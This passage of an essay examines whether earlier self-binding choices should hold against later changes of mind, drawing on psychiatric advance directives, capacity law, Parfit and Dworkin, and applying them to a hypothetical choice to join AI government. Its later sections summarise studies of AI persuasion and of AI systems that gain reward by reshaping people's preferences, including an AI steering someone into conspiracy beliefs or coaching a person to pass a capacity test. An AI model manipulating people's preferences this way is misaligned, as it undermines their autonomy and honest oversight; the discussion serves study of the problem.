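| Virginia | Clinicians can override it in an emergency | Changes need writing and two witnesses; the writer can revoke it in writing, by a clear oral statement or by destroying it |
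| Germany | Binds clinicians | No formal requirements |
| Netherlands | Binds the writer to advance consent | In writing |
| Washington State | Binds the writer to advance consent | As in Virginia, but the writer must also state whether she can revoke it after losing capacity |

Only the writer can revoke a directive, but it is often unclear whether she needs capacity to do so, because most of the statutes do not specify when someone must assess it. Washington requires the writer to decide in advance whether she can revoke the directive without capacity. The siblings could likewise say, when they first chose, whether a later request should count if others judged them incapable of deciding.

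Most users seem to prefer directives that they cannot revoke while they lack the competence to consent. Braun, Gaillard and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Health Service Users’ Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives*, found ten studies that covered revocation. Users preferred such directives in seven studies and were ambivalent in two. In the remaining study, they preferred being able to revoke a directive even without that competence.

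Unlike a cooling-off period, India's waiting period runs from the date of the previous directive. Someone who signs on 1 January and changes her mind the next day must wait until April to replace the directive, but if she changes her mind in May, she can replace it immediately. A similar rule for AI government would stop the sister from switching back and forth in her first weeks. It would not test a request she made ten years later, because she could act on it the same day.

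Gloeckler and colleagues think that strict rules make sense in the Netherlands and Washington, because a self-binding directive would be useless if the writer could easily cancel it in a crisis. They also see good reason for the relaxed rules in Germany and in England and Wales, where directives mainly refuse treatment and a change of mind means accepting help. They question India's three-month wait because it does not apply to directives about physical illness. The wait may reflect an assumption that people with mental illness make less reliable decisions, even when they are well.

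### Reform in England and Wales

Jessica had to fit her document around existing law, because no statute in England and Wales provides for self-binding. An independent review of the Mental Health Act 1983 had recommended legal support for advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes about care in case doctors later detain them. Parliament acted on this recommendation in the Mental Health Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the notice *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*.

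Section 44 of the Act requires NHS England and integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan health services, to arrange to provide information about advance choice documents and help people write them, though they have wide discretion over whom to help. A parliamentary committee had recommended giving patients a statutory right to make these documents, but the Act does not do so, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) explains. Someone like Jessica could put a self-binding request in such a document, and clinicians would have to consider it when providing treatment, but they would not have to follow it.

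These duties have not yet taken effect. The provisions that came into force on 18 February 2026 mainly concern restricted patients and prisoners, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the others. The UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* says officials must first publish a revised code of practice and train staff. The PSC, a consultancy, has invited autistic people and people with a learning disability to give their views on the code (*Mental Health Act Code of Practice Lived Experience Advisory Groups*). NHS Providers expects the whole Act to take eight to ten years to phase in (*The Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026).

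### What users and professionals think

The largest study of users' opinions is based on a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the answers of 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to have their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it" during an episode of illness. Of the 932, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13 per cent) were neutral and 90 (10 per cent) said no.

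The researchers also analysed written reasons from 565 people, of whom 463 (82 per cent) endorsed self-binding. This percentage is higher than the first mainly because neutral respondents were less likely to give reasons. Of these endorsers, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a clear shift in their thinking when they became ill, and most appeared to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost the capacity to decide. One person wrote that depression made her want to die, a wish she did not have when well.

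Sixty-five people rejected the idea and gave reasons. About half (33) had practical worries, for example that a directive might be out of date by the time it was needed. Twenty-six thought that what they wanted during an episode could still be valid, and the same number feared losing respect, autonomy or rights. One person wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed mania, found it productive, and did not want a psychiatrist to persuade them to agree to hospital treatment for it. A few instead worried that a directive might prevent doctors from giving the best treatment.

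These percentages may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6 per cent of those on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers as well as patients, and people who liked the idea of planning their care may have been more likely to take part. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which might have encouraged agreement. The survey still shows that many people with direct experience of the illness want the option, and that some strongly oppose it.

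*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons for and against self-binding given in 50 articles. Both sides appealed to autonomy. Supporters argued that a directive helps people live by their own long-term plans, while critics argued that it lets psychiatrists overrule what a patient wants now. Supporters also hoped that directives would reduce harm and improve patients' relationships with professionals. Critics doubted that clinicians could assess capacity reliably or put directives into practice, and some questioned whether the earlier self should have authority over the later one.

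People closer to psychiatric care raised few of these objections. The German researchers spoke to 22 people, including patients, relatives, professionals and academics. These participants mostly thought the benefits outweighed the risks, provided that patients had help with drafting and others monitored how directives were used. They were more critical of early compulsory medication than of early admission. In the Dutch study, participants worried about slow courts and directives that nobody could find in a crisis. Scholten and colleagues compared research from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and found broad agreement. The main concern that participants shared with the academic literature was pressure from relatives or professionals during drafting.

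Van Melle and colleagues suggest that the fundamental objections may not apply in practice, but their interviews are weak evidence. They reached patients through professionals who worked with directives, and every patient they interviewed had chosen to write one. People who had refused to sign a directive, or who bitterly regretted signing one, would have been unlikely to take part. The German participants were discussing an arrangement that German law did not provide for, so they could not report how it had worked.

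Some of the benefits users described do not depend on coercion. In the Dutch study, the policy expert had seen people continue outpatient treatment simply because having a directive gave them peace of mind. Staff or relatives can also persuade a patient to accept help by showing her what she wrote. The sister's friends could use her written refusal of AI government in the same way, by asking her to reread her reasons before she joined.

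### The disability-rights objection

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports people's right to plan in advance, but it objects to the legal ideas on which most self-binding directives rest. In General Comment No. 1, the Committee rejects the use of mental capacity to decide whose choices count and calls for an end to involuntary treatment. A self-binding directive usually takes effect when someone judges that the writer has lost capacity, and it then authorises treatment that she is refusing.

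Gergel and colleagues respond with users' own views. Many survey respondents said that illness impaired their decisions and that they wanted others to overrule them when it did. One described giving staff permission to detain her as a way of taking power back. The researchers argue that if people with the condition ask for capacity assessment and compulsory treatment, it is hard to maintain that these always violate their rights.

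Their reply is strongest as a defence of a voluntary scheme. Endorsement by 77 per cent of respondents could not justify imposing treatment on the other 23 per cent, but a self-binding directive applies only to the person who signs it. The reply is weaker when someone signed willingly and now objects, because she may have come to agree with the minority who regard their wishes during an episode as valid.

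Gloeckler and colleagues reply that the Committee's interpretation is disputed and that the UN convention itself does not reject the concept of mental capacity. The convention requires states to help people with disabilities exercise their legal capacity, and to respect their rights, will and preferences. Gloeckler and colleagues consider advance planning one way to do this.

The Committee's concern also applies to AI government. If others treated any request to leave as proof of incapacity, the brother could never make a valid one. A personalised capacity assessment would give him some protection, because he would have chosen the signs of incapacity himself, and a wish to leave need not be one of them.

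### Outcomes and scale

The evidence on outcomes comes from psychiatric advance directives in general. Gloeckler and colleagues cite a study by Tinland and colleagues (2022) and two systematic reviews for the finding that directives reduce involuntary admissions, but these studies did not test self-binding. Fewer involuntary admissions would also be a poor measure of success for Jessica's document, since she asked doctors to admit her against her will if she became severely manic. A trial of self-binding would need to count the harms each participant had hoped to avoid, such as losing a job, and ask participants about the coercion both during the crisis and after it.

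Even in the Netherlands, where the law has allowed self-binding since 2008, very few people have completed a directive, and professionals rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Many clinicians do not know about these directives. One participant in the Dutch study was shocked to learn that an option presented as new had existed for years. With so few cases, nobody can say how often courts or clinicians would activate directives too early, how often relatives would misuse them, or how many writers would later regret signing.

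A larger scheme would also take a lot of trained staff's time. In the London pilot that Jessica joined, each document took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes in a meeting with a clinician. At that rate, a million documents would take about 1.9 million hours. In their 2023 review, Stephenson and colleagues call for pilot projects with safeguards for informed consent, capacity assessment, drafting support and independent review. These safeguards add work, and an understaffed service might be tempted to replace them with a standard form and a signature.

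Psychiatric services could expand gradually and correct mistakes along the way. If AI government became available to a whole country at once, millions of people might need to record a choice quickly. Most would have neither Jessica's experience of earlier crises nor her weeks of discussion with family and a psychiatrist.

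## How can a passing shift be told from a considered change of mind?

Doctors usually check whether the person has decision-making capacity, and follow her present choice if she does. This works well when illness removes the ability to decide and recovery restores it. But someone can pass a capacity test after an episode has begun, and the sister might pass one easily after an AI had spent months persuading her to join.

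### Refusals by people who have capacity

In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen (2015) describe P, a 48-year-old man with bipolar disorder who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, and someone took his car. His family often notice and report the early symptoms, but P resists treatment at that stage and seems to be in control, so clinicians tend to consider him below the threshold for compulsory treatment until he is much worse. When well, he asks them to admit him as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control".

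A capacity test would pick out most people who are already severely manic. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. The impairment is strongly associated with a loss of insight into being ill and of appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself. Capacity often returns in about a month. But onset and recovery are usually gradual, so it is hard to say exactly when someone loses or regains capacity. A person's opinions may also change during a manic episode in ways that look coherent and even insightful.

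Gergel and Owen propose using a person's own warning signs to decide when to test capacity. For a person they call P, these signs include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. If the signs appeared, P's clinical team would offer him treatment. If he refused, assessors would test his capacity at once, using what he had written about his illness. He could be treated against his will only if the assessors found that he lacked capacity, and he could revoke the directive at any time while he had capacity.

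Gergel and Owen compare this with a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory care for a woman with bipolar disorder if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, and inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Healthy people do these things too, and Gergel and Owen object that without a capacity assessment nobody would know whether she had lost the ability to decide.

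Their own proposal might still not help P. He wants to be treated while he seems to be in control, but if he has capacity at that stage, he can revoke the directive. The proposal helps him only if his list leads assessors to notice a loss of capacity they would otherwise have missed.

Standing and Lawlor would go further in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*. They discuss "spiralling", in which someone with an episodic illness shows signs of an approaching relapse but may still count as competent (the word many ethicists use for having capacity). Standing (2019) explains in *Using Ulysses Contracts to prevent patients from spiralling into relapse* that the idea came from a friend with bipolar disorder who made regrettable decisions during relapses. Standing and Lawlor argue, among other things, that competence comes in degrees, so a spiralling patient may meet the usual standard and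 still be less competent than she was when she signed. They limit their case to people with severe episodic illness who have spiralled and relapsed before, and any restriction would be temporary.

The argument from degrees favours the earlier choice only when the person's competence has fallen since then. If the sister understands AI government much better after watching it for ten years than she did when she refused it, the same argument supports her request to join.

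Davis's *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) considers a patient who has enough capacity to refuse treatment, so others would normally have a duty to respect the refusal. Davis thinks enforcement can be justified even then. One reason to agree is that the patient will live with the consequences long after the episode ends, and the contract may give her more control over her life as a whole. But this holds only if she returns to the wishes she wrote down. P can expect to return to his, because he has done so many times. If the sister never changed her mind back, enforcing her earlier refusal would leave her with less control over her life.

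The opposing view is that a competent refusal should prevail. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses a condition that involves rapid emotional changes and self-destructive impulses. Some patients go to an emergency unit and ask for compulsory admission because they fear they will soon be unable to resist suicidal impulses. Psychiatrists in Stockholm recognised this practice, although the Swedish Mental Health Act does not provide for it. The patients are competent when they make the request, and most would probably still be competent if they later asked to leave.

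Supporters could call this self-paternalism, since the patient chose the restriction herself. Lundahl and colleagues reply that staff would still be detaining, and perhaps restraining or medicating, a person who competently objects. They think only a clear benefit could justify this, and the evidence does not show one. Several clinical guidelines advise against hospital stays of more than a few days for these patients, partly because compulsory care may weaken their ability to look after themselves. Lundahl and colleagues also reject the argument that the disorder's effects on the brain take away free will. Everyone's choices have some basis in the brain, so the argument would also permit compulsory care for healthy people.

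They conclude that patients should not be forced into care if there is serious doubt that they lack capacity or would benefit, even if they agreed to it beforehand. They take no position on other diagnoses, and accept that such contracts may suit mania because patients do lose competence. By their standard, others should not hold either sibling to a binding choice about AI government, because both may remain fully competent and nobody could be confident that enforcing the choice would benefit them.

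### Five tests compared

Besides assessing the person's capacity, others could ask how long the new preference lasts, whether it fits her long-held values, whether someone manipulated her, or whether she later approves of what they did. Each test could give the wrong answer about the sister's request to join.

| Test | A passing shift it could accept | A considered change it could reject |
|---|---|---|
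| Capacity | She reasons well, but from false information that an AI gave her | She decided after years of thought, but is ill on the day of the assessment |
| Persistence | An AI renews her enthusiasm every day | She has good reasons but cannot wait, because her child needs treatment now |
| Fit with long-held values | An AI has convinced her that her values always required her to join | Ten years of evidence have changed what she values |
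| Absence of manipulation | The manipulation left no trace | An AI told her the truth, but the assessors treat all AI influence as manipulation |
| Later endorsement | Life under the AI leads her to approve of having joined | She decided carefully but regrets it after some bad luck |

*Binding the Self* (2023) gives a precise version of the test of values, arguing that a Ulysses contract has authority only if the person's earlier choice is a better expression of the values she still holds than her present choice is. On this account, the earlier choice gets no extra weight for coming first. The test would support P's directive if, when manic, he still valued his home and his relationships and was endangering both. It is harder to apply to the sister. Suppose she refused AI government because she valued independence, and now says that security matters more to her. Assessors would have to decide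 whether she still values independence but has lost sight of it, or no longer values it at all. It is a further question whether a lasting change of character would release her from the earlier choice.

A person's later endorsement may not avoid such judgements, even though she gives it herself, because the treatment may have produced it. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a 1982 case from the *Hastings Center Report*, in which a man called J.S. agreed to take part in research on an experimental medication and later refused. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so staff withdrew him. Once he was taking his antipsychotic medication again, he begged for another chance.

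His regret suggests that the staff made a mistake, but he expressed it only after medication had changed his thinking. If they had forced him to continue and the experimental drug had worked, any thanks would also have come after treatment had changed his thinking. This problem is less serious in his case because what he wanted after treatment matched what he had wanted before he refused. If the sister joined and then approved, her approval would not match anything she had said when she first chose. If life under the AI led 95 per cent of people to approve of joining, whether they had joined on a passing shift or after a considered change of mind, her approval would not help us tell which of the two had led her to join.

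### The cost of a test's mistakes

The earlier threshold for binding assumed that nobody could tell the two kinds of request apart. Even an imperfect test changes the calculation. As before, p is the chance that a request comes from a passing shift, and D and C are the harms of wrongly releasing someone and of wrongly holding her to her choice. Let m be the share of passing shifts that the test wrongly accepts, and f the share of considered changes that it wrongly rejects. The expected loss from a request is:

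p × m × D + (1 − p) × f × C

With the earlier figures of p = 0.6, C = 3 and D = 2, always binding (m = 0, f = 1) and always releasing (m = 1, f = 0) each lose 1.2. A test with m = 0.2 and f = 0.1 loses 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, less than a third as much. A test with m = 0.9 and f = 0.1 loses 1.08 + 0.12 = 1.2, no better than having no test, because it accepts 90 per cent of both passing shifts and considered changes and so does not distinguish between them.

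The value of a test also depends on D. If D were 0.5, the figure used earlier for a stay that the sister could soon end, always releasing would lose 0.3 and the better test would lose 0.18, so the test would save little. If D were 12, the test would lose 1.56 and always binding would lose 1.2, so binding would be better than relying on a test that detects four out of five passing shifts. With f still at 0.1, the test would have to wrongly accept fewer than 15 per cent of passing shifts to be worth using.

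Repeated requests make a mistaken acceptance more likely, and an AI trying to get her to join would need only one. Suppose she may apply once a year, all her requests come from passing shifts, and the test wrongly accepts 20 per cent of such requests, independently each time. The chance that it accepts at least one of five requests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

### When an AI may have caused the shift

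Gergel and Owen would allow a self-binding directive only if the person had clear past experience of her episodes, their consequences and their treatment. They also expect her to recover capacity fully between episodes. The siblings lack this experience, and the sister may have no episode to recover from, so there may never be a time when everyone agrees she is well again.

Unlike mania, an AI that was trying to recruit the sister could also adapt to a capacity test, by finding out how assessors would judge her request and preparing her to satisfy them.

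Current AI systems are already persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

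AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses for success. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

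The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. Asking the sister whether an AI had deceived her would therefore be a weak test for manipulation.

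A waiting period looks more promising. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

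If one conversation had prompted the sister's request, most of its influence would probably have faded within a year. But an AI government next door could talk to her every day, and these experiments did not test daily persuasion. A wait would be a better test if she had no contact with the AI during it, though that would also cut her off from honest information she might need to reach a considered change of mind. Fading would not prove manipulation, since people also forget good arguments.

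These numbers may not carry over to AI government. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and people may be much harder to persuade about who should rule them. On the other hand, none of the AI systems in the experiments was superintelligent.

### What should an AI aim at if it can change what people want?

An AI that had no wish to recruit the sister and only wanted to do what she preferred would still have to decide which of her preferences to follow, and its actions might change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically.

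A standard model of AI decision-making has situations s, actions a, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each move from one situation to the next. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and each action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

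In one example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 but, once he believes the theories, scores each further exposure at 100. An AI that maximises the total of these scores will influence him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. No policy is best by both Bob's original standards and his later ones, because he would never want this influence before he changed and would always want it afterwards.

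Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also describe influence that many people would call good. For example, the AI might have encouraged Bob to take up a sport that he hated at first and later loved. A record of what someone preferred at each moment therefore cannot show whether a shift was legitimate.

They compare eight notions of alignment, each a different answer to what the AI should maximise. All of them have a serious weakness.

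| Notion | What the AI maximises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | The AI can gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The whole course of events, by her final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if she approves at the end |
| Initial reward | The whole course of events, by her first preferences | It can lock her into old preferences or make her lastingly unhappy |
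| Natural shifts reward | Events as judged by the preferences she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences would have developed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction from the next step only | Some influence works in a single step, and the AI is less capable |
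| Privileged reward | Events as judged by one set of preferences treated as correct | Someone must choose the correct set, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | An option at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have | Inaction may be the only such option |

Several of these notions have the same faults as the five tests. Final reward depends on what the sister later endorses, so an AI could satisfy it by changing what she approves of. Natural shifts reward resembles a test for manipulation, because it depends on what she would have wanted without the AI.

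An AI that optimized for initial reward would treat her first refusal as permanent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his first preference would make him a poet and keep him working as one.

They classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward. An AI might sincerely try to serve the sister's idealised values, but someone would first have to decide which idealisation of her was correct.

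ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. If the sister asked to join, the AI would leave her outside even if her new reasons were excellent, because helping her would be worse than inaction by the standards she held when she refused. It is unclear what inaction would mean for the brother, because the AI already governs him and could either do nothing new or stop governing him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define in practice.

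Their model assumes that the AI knows a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them, so the problem remains even with perfect measurement. The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in real systems.

### Limits on influence

One response is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant, agreed on by the people affected. It suggests that a good assistant would let someone's values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating her. The focus is then on how the sister came to want something rather than on what she wants, but people would still have to agree on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

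*Constructive Alignment* (2026) is more specific. Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, and they think it unrealistic to prevent all influence. They propose five limits on how an AI may change a person:

- It should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values.
- At the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
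- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from the course they would have taken under some baseline.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Like later endorsement, the second limit is circular, because she judges the outcome with preferences the AI may have shaped. The other limits offer some protection. An AI that won her approval with false claims would break the fourth, and one that changed her very quickly would break the third. A slow and truthful campaign might satisfy all five, although it is not obvious that the result would be a passing shift.

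Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of each limit open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention would not suit someone whose preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction. The choice of baseline could decide the sister's case. If the baseline is a world with no AI government, almost everything she had learned in ten years of watching one would count as AI influence. Only the AI's attempts to recruit her would count if the baseline is a world where it governed its own population and never tried to recruit her.

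The sister could settle part of this when she first refused, by writing down which kinds of influence she would accept. She might accept published evidence about how people fared under the AI, and reject private conversations with systems built to recruit her. Assessors could then check how she had reached her new opinion, and would rely less on guessing which opinion was really hers. This would resemble a personalised capacity assessment, although she would be guessing which influences might mislead her.

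## Does an earlier choice bind a person who has changed?

Suppose assessors find no illness, false information or manipulation behind the sister's request to join. She wants to join because what she cares about has changed over ten years. When she refused AI government, she gave her friends the legal power to block any later application and made them promise to use it. They must now decide whether she can release them from a promise they made to her before she changed.

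Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it arises in a promise between a husband and wife and in the instructions people leave in case they develop dementia. Applying their arguments to the siblings is again an inference.

### The nineteenth-century Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, after losing his ideals, he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

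She might refuse because she thinks something has clouded his judgement. For the same reason, a friend can ignore an addict who begs for the cigarettes he asked her to withhold, and the crew could ignore Odysseus. But she may think his judgement is clear, and most people believe that a man of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever the promise says. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) retells the story and compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

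If the wife accepts that rule, she can refuse her husband's request only by believing that he is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise. Parfit thinks she might sincerely believe this. She loved and married the young idealist, and doing what her middle-aged husband wants would feel like betraying that young man. She would be like someone who promised a friend to help his children and cannot be released from the promise because the friend has died.

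### Connectedness and continuity

The wife's belief makes more sense given two relations that Parfit describes between the parts of a life. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. A man who cannot remember a certain day ten years ago has no direct memory link to it, but he still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, he remembered the day before.

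A person can therefore be continuous with an earlier self whom she barely resembles. Suppose, for illustration, that we could count these links, and that each year a woman kept 93 per cent of her remaining ones. After ten years she would have about 48 per cent of the original links (0.93¹⁰). If she kept 80 per cent a year, she would have about 11 per cent, but the chain would be unbroken in both cases.

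Parfit contrasts two views about what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond the psychological and bodily links between a person's earlier and later life, and it holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which he supports, identity consists in those links. He compares a person to a nation. Once we know how far England's people and political system lasted through the Norman Conquest, we have nothing more to find out about whether the nation survived.

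The Complex View could weaken a person's authority over her later life. Parfit assumes that a morally important relation may matter less when it is weaker, as when people think they owe less to a remote cousin than to a parent. He suggests that a convict may deserve less punishment if only weak links connect him to the man who committed the crime, and that an old promise may bind the person who made it less strongly. The sister's refusal had authority because she was deciding about her own life. If only weak links connect her to the woman now living that life, this reason is weaker.

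Parfit says that the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible but does not entail them. Someone could accept the view and still believe that later selves inherit commitments, as children perhaps inherit those of their parents.

A weaker connection to a future self is not always a loss. In one of Parfit's examples, hypnosis rids him of his laziness, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, and he thinks the improvement outweighs the lost links. He cares both about how closely he is connected to a future self and about whether he values what that self will be like. When the sister refused AI government, she might have been glad to learn that she would one day be less fearful but horrified to learn that she would stop caring about independence, even if both changes broke the same number of links.

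### The later self's complaint

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the story conflicts with a view Parfit himself finds plausible, that a person can bind only his present self by a promise. The young Russian signs away an inheritance that will come to his later self. If the middle-aged man is so different that he can no longer release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to commit him.

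The wife has presumably changed as well. Beck supposes that twenty years have passed, and if that is long enough for the husband to become a new person, the wife may also have become a new person, one who never made the promise. If the loss of his ideals amounts to the husband's death, she is now a widow, but the document requires a wife's consent. Both may have changed only in part, in which case she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her from it. Beck sees no way to tell whether these cancel out.

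A defender of the story could reply that the young man was making a gift, and that people often give away things their heirs would have liked to keep. This reply is less convincing for the sister, who gave nothing to anyone. She signed away a later woman's freedom to choose how to live, which she had no right to do if that woman is someone else.

Parfit's discussion of fairness within a life supports the same complaint. He considers imposing a hardship on a child for the sake of the adult the child will become. He says that someone who accepts his account of identity could call this unfair, just as it would be unfair to impose the hardship for another person's benefit. In the sister's case, the older woman bears the burden of a choice that assured the younger woman her values would prevail.

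It is easy to confuse three claims about a person who has changed. Each gives the sister's friends different instructions.

| Claim about the woman who asks to join | What her friends should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone else | Keep faith with the earlier woman, or stop imposing that woman's choice on a stranger | The claim supports both answers |
| She is the same person, but her earlier choice has lost some authority | Weigh the old refusal against the new request, and give it less weight the more she has changed | Nobody can say how much less |
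| She is the same person, with full authority to revise her choice | Let her join | Nobody could bind herself against a change of mind that she reached with capacity |

### Margo and precedent autonomy

In debates about dementia, philosophers have argued that the patient may be a new person, whom the earlier self's choices should not bind. Their usual example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, who met her as a medical student, called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that before her illness Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needed such treatment, her doctors would have to decide whether to follow the directive and let her die, even though she was happy.

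Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in the pleasure of doing something, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives casual golf as an example of an experiential interest. People who don't enjoy golf are not making a mistake, and their lives are no worse without it. But people are worse off if they fail to satisfy their critical interests. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* gives the example of parents who give up sleep to raise their children. Margo's enjoyment of her days is an experiential interest. Her earlier wish not to live with dementia reflects a critical interest because it was about her whole life, and Dworkin gives it priority.

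Dworkin had already made a separate argument from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which compares two explanations of why we should respect people's unwise choices. The *evidentiary view* says we should respect them because people generally know their own interests best. This gives little support to directives, or to the siblings' first choices, because people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never encountered.

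On the *integrity view*, which Dworkin prefers, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, even if they do it badly. To control her whole life, a person must be able to decide what will happen to her once she loses capacity. Doctors should therefore follow the decisions she made beforehand (her precedent autonomy), even if she wants something else by then.

Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one, then needs blood and pleads for it. If the man is still competent, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even if everyone expected him to be appalled the next day. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin's answer depends on whether the man was able to change his mind in the sense that autonomy requires, since he wants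 the blood and would regret it in both cases.

Dworkin admits that the argument has harsh results. It would mean refusing life-prolonging care to an incompetent patient who pleaded for it, if she had signed such a directive and had not changed her mind while competent. People might give in to her out of humanity, but he thinks that would violate her autonomy.

He also requires the patient to have actually made a decision with the later circumstances in mind. A guess at what would best suit the patient's character is not enough. An AI that worked out what the sister's idealised self would choose, as Yudkowsky proposed, would not respect her precedent autonomy, however good its guess.

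### The case for the present patient

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, argues that our duties to protect people living with disabilities, together with the shortcomings of deciding in advance, justify limits on what a directive can control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument that it is unclear why Margo's past interests should count, since any decision about her care can affect only her present and future.

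According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Dresser was also the first to raise an objection about identity. If dementia has destroyed the links between the patient and the woman who signed the directive, the patient may be a new person, and the directive would let one person decide another's fate. The philosopher Allen Buchanan named this the slavery argument, and David DeGrazia calls it the someone-else problem. The objection starts from the same idea as the Russian wife's belief but leads to the opposite result, because it protects the present self.

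Buchanan argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that identity could require quite a low degree of continuity, since people remain themselves through great changes in memory and character. Only very severe damage would then end a patient's identity, and he argues that such damage also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person at all, which leaves no new person for the directive to wrong. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and says that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

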